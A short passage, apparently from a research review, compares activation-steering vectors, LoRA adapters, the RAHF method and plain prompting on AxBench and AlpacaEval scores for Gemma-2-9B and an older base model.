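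How researchers obtain a vector also matters. On ten AxBench concepts, *Why Steering Works* reports a score of 1.06 for an average activation difference in Gemma-2-9B. Vectors trained on the model's output scored between 1.45 and 1.65, about the same as LoRA adapters, which scored between 1.52 and 1.65. These scores are hard to compare with AxBench's own because they cover so few concepts, but they suggest that the low score comes more from averaging than from using a vector.

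RAHF trains an adapter on activation differences instead of output text, so it could have some of the weakness of average differences, though its preference training and separate shifts for each token should help.

Prompting is the harder baseline to beat. It works well on AxBench partly because developers had already trained the models to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues' base model had much less of that training, so a prompt would probably have helped it less. But on the newer Gemma-2-9B, Wedgwood and colleagues' prompt asking for good answers did almost exactly as well as RAHF-SCIT on AlpacaEval.
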